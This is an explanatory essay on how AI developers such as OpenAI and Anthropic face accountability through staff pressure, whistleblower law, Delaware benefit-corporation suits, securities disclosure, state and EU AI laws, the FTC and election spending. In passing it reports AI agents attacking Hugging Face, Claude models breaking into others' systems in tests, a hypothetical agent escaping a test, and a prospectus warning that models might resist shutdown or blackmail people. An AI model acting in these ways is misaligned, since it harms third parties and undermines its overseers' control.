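OpenAI said it was moving the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group so that they would not work in isolation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the journalist Aaron Holmes took this explanation seriously but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

A safety researcher who works alongside the engineers can change how they train a model, while product teams can ignore a separate safety group until the model is finished. But a separate team has a budget that outsiders can compare with what the company promised, and a leader who can say publicly that the company broke its promise. Once the researchers had dispersed, nobody could easily check how much compute safety work received.

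OpenAI has since broken up two more teams. One, the AGI Readiness team, advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the other members elsewhere. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He left mainly to publish more freely.

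OpenAI created its mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its head, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, sees the change as part of a broader effort to spread safety work across research and product teams.

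The team was less technical than that headline suggests. According to Data Phoenix, it explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and checked that the company's operations were consistent with it. OpenAI probably lost little safety research by closing the team, but it did lose a group responsible for that check.

### Counting safety staff

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring. He said their number had fallen from about 30 to 16. He knew the teams well, but he was also one of OpenAI's strongest critics, and the count depends on whose work qualifies as AGI safety.

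Comparable figures for other companies are scarce. Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. It had nearly doubled while OpenAI's teams were shrinking, though the researchers did not give its size. The roughly 90 people Google moved into its policy department in 2026 worked on responsibility more broadly, so counting them as part of this group would be misleading.

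Anthropic doesn't publish a comparable number either, but it has hired people who left OpenAI, including Leike. He joined in May 2024 to do much the same work, so his resignation hurt OpenAI's safety research more than the industry's. Anthropic has also lost staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led one of its safeguards research teams, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

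### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 usually said little about why. That month, Vox reported that the company had required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose their vested equity.

These terms were unusually harsh because employees normally keep whatever has vested. The researcher in the earlier example would have risked the $2.5 million she already owned as well as the $1.5 million she was still earning. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, which was most of what he had.

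Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. He may have signed them without reading closely. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and several of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their vested stock.

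Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and said it would not cancel their equity. It still had leverage because it could leave people out of tender offers, and stock in a private company is of little use to someone who can't sell it. In June 2024, after CNBC reported on this, OpenAI said it would treat current and former employees alike. A stock-market listing largely removes this leverage, since former staff can sell to anyone once their lock-up ends.

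In July 2024, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had barred people from criticising the company. He said Anthropic was removing these clauses and that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns.

### Protection for people who speak up

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. If that failed, they wanted staff to be able to go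 public without punishment.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October, and Anthropic already let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. Both are useful, but the people who receive such a report often work for the executives it is about.

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, made some of this compulsory when it took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if those activities are legal. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform directors about the reports at least every quarter.

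The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer on a product team who happens to find a dangerous result. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so it may do little to help the employees who believe OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026 over their contact with evaluators.

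A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people, including contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Congress does not appear to have passed it. If it doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How far staff pressure works

Resignations are the most visible form of pressure, but hard to interpret. People who resign over safety know the company well, but they are not a random sample of its staff. Satisfied colleagues have no reason to write an open letter, and worried ones with a lot of unvested stock have a financial incentive to stay quiet. So neither a resignation nor a lack of public complaints shows what most employees think.

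Such testimony is strongest when it concerns something the person saw and others can confirm. Leike's complaint about compute meets this standard because five other people backed it up. His broader judgement that OpenAI had put products first deserves attention, but colleagues with the same information disagreed. A prediction of catastrophe depends on arguments about AI that outsiders can assess for themselves.

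Staff have won concessions most easily when the company was embarrassed and had little to lose by giving in. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days of the first report and lost almost nothing by doing so. It did not bring back the Superalignment team or announce a new share of compute for safety, which would have left less compute for its products.

Google staff won a larger concession in 2018, when several thousand of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025.

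In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed a joint letter on AI policy. Acting together makes it harder for a company to punish any one signatory. Because staff at competing companies are asking for the same thing, it also addresses the usual objection that a company can't act alone.

But even if all the signatories had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up only about 11% of the two companies' staff. In 2023, about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and they forced the board to take Altman back. A signature without that threat puts much less pressure on a company. Two months after the July letter, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. The letter may have encouraged them, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the same month, which gave both men another strong reason.

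## Accountability to courts, regulators and investors

Courts and regulators can give a company orders, and investors can ask a court to do so. Employees don't have that power, though they can embarrass the company or leave it. But courts, regulators and investors can each act only on certain grounds, and the people with the most reason to complain about an unsafe model often have no legal right to do so.

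### Who can sue over the public benefit

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce that duty.

In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that was about $19.3 billion of stock. In a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore cut the minimum by a factor of almost 10,000. At the $83 offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The researcher in the earlier example, who owned 25,000 shares worth $100 each, could sue by herself.

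OpenAI is still private, so its critics would need to own about $25 billion of stock at its latest valuation. Microsoft and SoftBank each own that much, but neither invested to slow the company down.

Small stockholders may once have been able to avoid the minimum by suing in their own names, because the 2019 text of Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* applied it only to suits brought on the company's behalf. The current text applies it to any action to enforce the balance, including suits in a stockholder's own name.

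People who own no stock can't sue on this ground. The law requires directors to weigh the interests of everyone the company materially affects, but it also says that directors owe those people no duty. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could try to sue the developer for negligence, but it could not argue that the directors had failed to balance patients' safety against revenue. A patient who owned $2 million of the company's stock could make that argument as a stockholder.

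This limit has a practical reason. OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity, and if directors owed a duty to everyone, anyone could challenge any decision. But the law leaves enforcement to stockholders, who are the most likely to profit when a company neglects other people's interests.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can fill some of this gap at OpenAI because a charity controls it. No charity controls Anthropic, so they lack that basis for oversight there. Their oversight of OpenAI may also weaken. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify their 2025 agreement to make a stock-market listing easier.

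Stockholders also need information before they can sue. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must send them a statement of its objectives, how it measures progress and how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and the measures. The law doesn't require an independent audit, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out. The company also doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

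Nonprofits disclose more in one respect, because they must file public documents with the tax authorities every year. Willison (2026) could read Anthropic's early charters only because somebody had obtained them from Delaware and shared them online. In 2021 the company's stated purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later changed this to the long-term benefit of humanity. Both purposes are so broad that a stockholder would struggle to prove that the company had failed to pursue them.

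### The first court decision

Delaware created public benefit corporations in 2013, but no Delaware court ruled on what their directors owe stockholders until 29 July 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students at American universities.

MPower was about to fall below the minimum cash balance it had promised its lenders. Two investment funds that already owned part of the company offered $20 million, later raised to about $28 million. In return, they could convert roughly $109 million of existing debt into stock at $2.25 a share. At that price the debt would become about 48 million shares, compared with about 7 million at the $15.50 a share investors had paid in 2021. The deal could raise the funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

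A committee of independent directors at MPower approved the deal without a stockholder vote, although holders of more than half the stock had demanded one and the company's chief executive and lawyers had recommended it. Stockholders who owned about 30% of the company then sued, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). They held far more than the 2% required to sue, but lost before the court heard any evidence.

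The judge, Nathan Cook, relied on a safe harbour in the statute, under which directors satisfy their duties to stockholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". He treated the last condition as a test for waste, which plaintiffs can rarely meet because they must show that the company received practically nothing in return. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested but complained that it had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Cook suggested that even under a stricter test, they would also have had to show that the committee had failed to inform itself about the students and MPower's public purpose.

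Cook also ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to seek the highest price when they sell control of it. If other judges follow him, a board in the position of Twitter's in 2022 could turn down a very high bid from a buyer it considered dangerous.

Simmerman and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that informed and disinterested boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its listing. Gibson Dunn warns against drawing broad conclusions from the ruling. The plaintiffs made several damaging concessions and never used their right to ask for the company's internal records before suing. A higher court could also disagree with Cook, who did not decide whether judges should examine a sale of control more strictly.

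### What a lawsuit over safety would have to prove

Suppose Anthropic's board allows the release of a model that its safety staff opposed, and a stockholder with $2 million of shares sues. She could argue that the directors had a conflict of interest because they own stock and would profit from the release, but under the statute, owning stock does not by itself create such a conflict. She could also argue that the decision was irrational, but a court would be very unlikely to call it waste, because almost any release brings in revenue.

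The shareholder's best argument would be that the directors were uninformed. If they had read the test results and heard from the safety staff, she would probably lose, even if they then made a terrible choice. She would have a better chance if executives had hidden the results from them, but she would first have to find that out, so a request for internal records is important. Even if she won, the directors might not owe damages. When directors have no conflict of interest, the law does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as bad faith unless the charter says otherwise, and charters usually protect directors from paying damages for honest mistakes.

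The same rules protect a board that chooses safety. If Anthropic's directors held back a model and the company lost $4 billion, investors who sued would face the same tests. The rules give a strong legal defence to careful directors, but also to careless ones who keep good minutes. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes the discretion that OpenAI and Anthropic have given their boards as "outsized".

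A different kind of claim might work better against a board that ignored safety altogether. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. In 2021 a judge let stockholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 Max crashes, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Directors of an AI company could face a similar suit if they never asked about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees on safety, so a plaintiff would have to show that these committees did no real monitoring.

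### Lawsuits over founders' votes and authors' books

Investors have recently had more success defending their own voting power. Delaware's Court of Chancery blocked the internet company Cloudflare's plan to preserve its founders' voting control, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. The court found a reasonable chance that a special committee had tried to appease the founders instead of serving the company.

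Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that Meta's investors have sued over a similar plan, which they say would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock without giving up control. The court has set a hearing for January, according to Law360. These suits could make a founder easier to challenge, but the investors are suing to protect the value of their stock and might use a victory to demand faster growth.

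Anthropic's public stockholders would find it harder to bring such a case. The company created the founders' special share before it listed and warned buyers that it might be difficult to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). People who bought the stock anyway can't easily claim that the founders took their votes away.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had copied pirated books to train its models, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. This was the company's largest known settlement, equal to about a third of its revenue for the year. It came to roughly $3,000 for each of 500,000 books.

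Copyright law gave the authors an advantage that victims of an unsafe model would not have. American courts can award a fixed range of damages for each copied work, up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, so an author doesn't have to prove how much money they lost. A hospital that sued over a cyberattack would have to show that the model had caused the damage and that the developer had been careless. The settlement required Anthropic to delete the disputed data but not to change its models, so it could continue to sell Claude.

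### What a listed company has to disclose

A listed company in the United States must publish its accounts and promptly report certain major events. It must also avoid misleading investors about anything "material", which roughly means anything a reasonable investor would consider important.

A safety problem can be important to the public without being important to investors. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. The damage would equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Investors might still care, because the incident could lead to new laws or drive customers away. But if a similar escape happened inside the company and did no damage, managers could reasonably conclude that they had nothing to report.

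The rules on reporting hacks have a similar gap. A listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule mainly covers harm to the company's own systems and data. It might not apply if a Claude model broke into somebody else's systems, as Claude models did during tests in 2026.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue a company that misleads investors, and so can the investors. People who bought stock in Anthropic's offering can sue over a false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If someone bought 1,000 shares at $83 and the price fell to $60 because Anthropic had concealed an accident, she could claim up to $23,000. The victims of the accident would get nothing from her lawsuit. Such suits help people other than investors only if the threat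 of being sued makes the company more honest.

### How Anthropic warns investors about catastrophe

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models could improve too quickly for the company to evaluate them and make them safe.

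Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually specific about loss of control. It warns that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, a flaw could pass from one generation to the next and be hard to find. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this went beyond an ordinary technology risk and was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

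Readers of Anthropic's safety reports already knew most of this, but they can learn more from the section on insurance, where Anthropic says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic is in effect telling investors that some of the possible damage is too large for anyone to pay for, which limits how much the threat of lawsuits can make a company careful.

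Anthropic also warns that its public positions on AI safety could lead to political retaliation, including investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government procurement and visa problems for its staff, according to the Greek site Newsbeast, citing Politico. The company had good reason to list this risk, since the Pentagon had tried to ban it. In late June the Commerce Department had also lifted export restrictions on two of its models. Many of the powers that let a government order AI companies to be careful could also be used to punish a company for seeking stricter rules.

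Companies have a selfish reason to write long warnings, because if the stock falls, they can point to the page where they described the danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* noted that Anthropic even warns that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". This warning makes it harder to accuse the company of promising investors that it would benefit humanity.

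But a warning doesn't protect a company that describes something as merely possible after it has happened. Alphabet, for example, found a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' data. In its next quarterly reports, it didn't mention the flaw and told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic avoided this mistake in its first risk factor by disclosing that its models have already behaved in unintended ways.

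Fear of lawsuits makes companies disclose actual incidents in a prospectus, which is useful to the public. It also makes them list every danger they can think of, which is much less useful because they don't say how likely each one is, so a prospectus can meet the SEC's requirements without showing whether the next model is safe.

### AI laws in the United States and Europe

Until recently, companies' safety policies were also voluntary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the only outside penalty it risked by breaking its own policy was damage to its reputation, as TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out. Six months later, Congress still had not required AI developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

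California was the first state to make AI companies' safety policies binding. Its law SB 53 requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
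|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
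| Time Anthropic needs to earn the maximum | 8 minutes | 8 to 23 minutes | About 18 hours |

The last row uses Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $185 million a day, and the highest EU fine it could face in 2026. A $1 million fine can't deter a company that size if a release is worth billions. The American laws rely more on the embarrassment of an official finding, and on the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow.

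Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, but it can't repeal a state law by itself.

SB 53 still lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore legally drop its general promise to pause. The law mainly stops a company from leaving a promise on its website while secretly ignoring it.

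Vague promises also remain hard to enforce, and a company that writes its own rules can make them vague enough to be almost impossible to break. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

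SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model's use of deception to get around the company's controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report the attack might depend on whether the agents had deceived the company.

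California has nevertheless shown that it will sue. Its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, cites 80 incidents. If a court treated each one as a separate violation of SB 53 and imposed the maximum fine every time, OpenAI would owe $80 million, or about 14 hours of revenue at its current run rate. An order to change how the company trains or monitors its agents would matter much more.

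The EU AI Act allows larger fines. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which few other outside bodies can do.

The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's revenue, so fast-growing companies face a much smaller penalty than their current size suggests. Anthropic's maximum is about $138 million in 2026, based on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, and will be at least $1 billion in 2027. Alphabet's maximum is already around $12 billion, based on 2025 revenue of about $400 billion.

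Companies can show they comply with the European rules by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the law and find another way to show that it does.

### The FTC inquiry and the White House accord

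On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though confirming an investigation is not the same as accusing a company of wrongdoing. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that incident can't have been the original reason for it.

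The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and can demand internal documents. If a company told customers that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities and then skipped the tests, the agency could treat the claim as deceptive. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it first obtains an order and then seeks a penalty if the company breaks that order.

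Google settled an FTC privacy case in 2011 and paid $22.5 million in a second one a year later, a record at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times. In 2019 the FTC got $5 billion from Facebook for breaking an earlier privacy order. The first order against an AI company might therefore look mild, but it would make the next violation much more expensive.

The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding", includes promises of outside audits and board safety committees. No court can enforce those promises, so the accord gives outsiders less power than any of these laws do.

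The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company falsely told investors that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls, the investors could sue. This risk gives companies a reason to keep their public promises or to make fewer of them.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies facing new rules also try to influence the people who write them. According to federal disclosures for 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent around $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so these figures don't show how much each company spent to influence AI law.

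Much larger sums have gone into elections. An American super PAC can raise unlimited money to support or attack candidates, as long as it discloses its donors and doesn't coordinate its spending with a candidate.

| Group | Main known backers | Announced amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national AI policy instead of separate state laws |
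| Meta's state committees | Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | State politicians who support the American AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | AI safeguards, including room for states to act |

Leading the Future argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. This is a reasonable concern, especially for start-ups that can't afford lawyers in every state. But the largest companies would also benefit if Congress replaced state laws with a weaker national one. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so it is a poor example of a law that hurts start-ups.

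Brockman gave his money personally, and OpenAI said in early 2026 that it did not fund super PACs. Federal filings also show he gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. That position is compatible with the aims of Leading the Future, because a company can support a national law partly to override state laws.

Meta has divided its money among several committees. One supports politicians in California, and others work in states such as Texas and Illinois. State elections are cheaper to influence than national ones, and states have passed most of the American laws that bind AI companies. The $65 million Meta plans to spend is about 0.1% of its 2025 profit.

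Two former members of Congress from opposite parties lead Public First Action, a nonprofit that says most Americans want stricter rules for AI and that somebody has to counter the industry's spending. The group doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced its gift. Critics such as David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would protect it from competitors.

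Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that force its competitors to take precautions it already takes. But the accusation fits SB 53 poorly, because that law, which Anthropic supported, applies to Anthropic and largely exempts small competitors. The $20 million donation was a small expense for Anthropic, which earns that much in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. An allied group ran advertisements attacking his past work for the data company Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities. Voters who saw the advertisements might not have known that AI regulation was the reason for them, but legislators considering similar bills would have.
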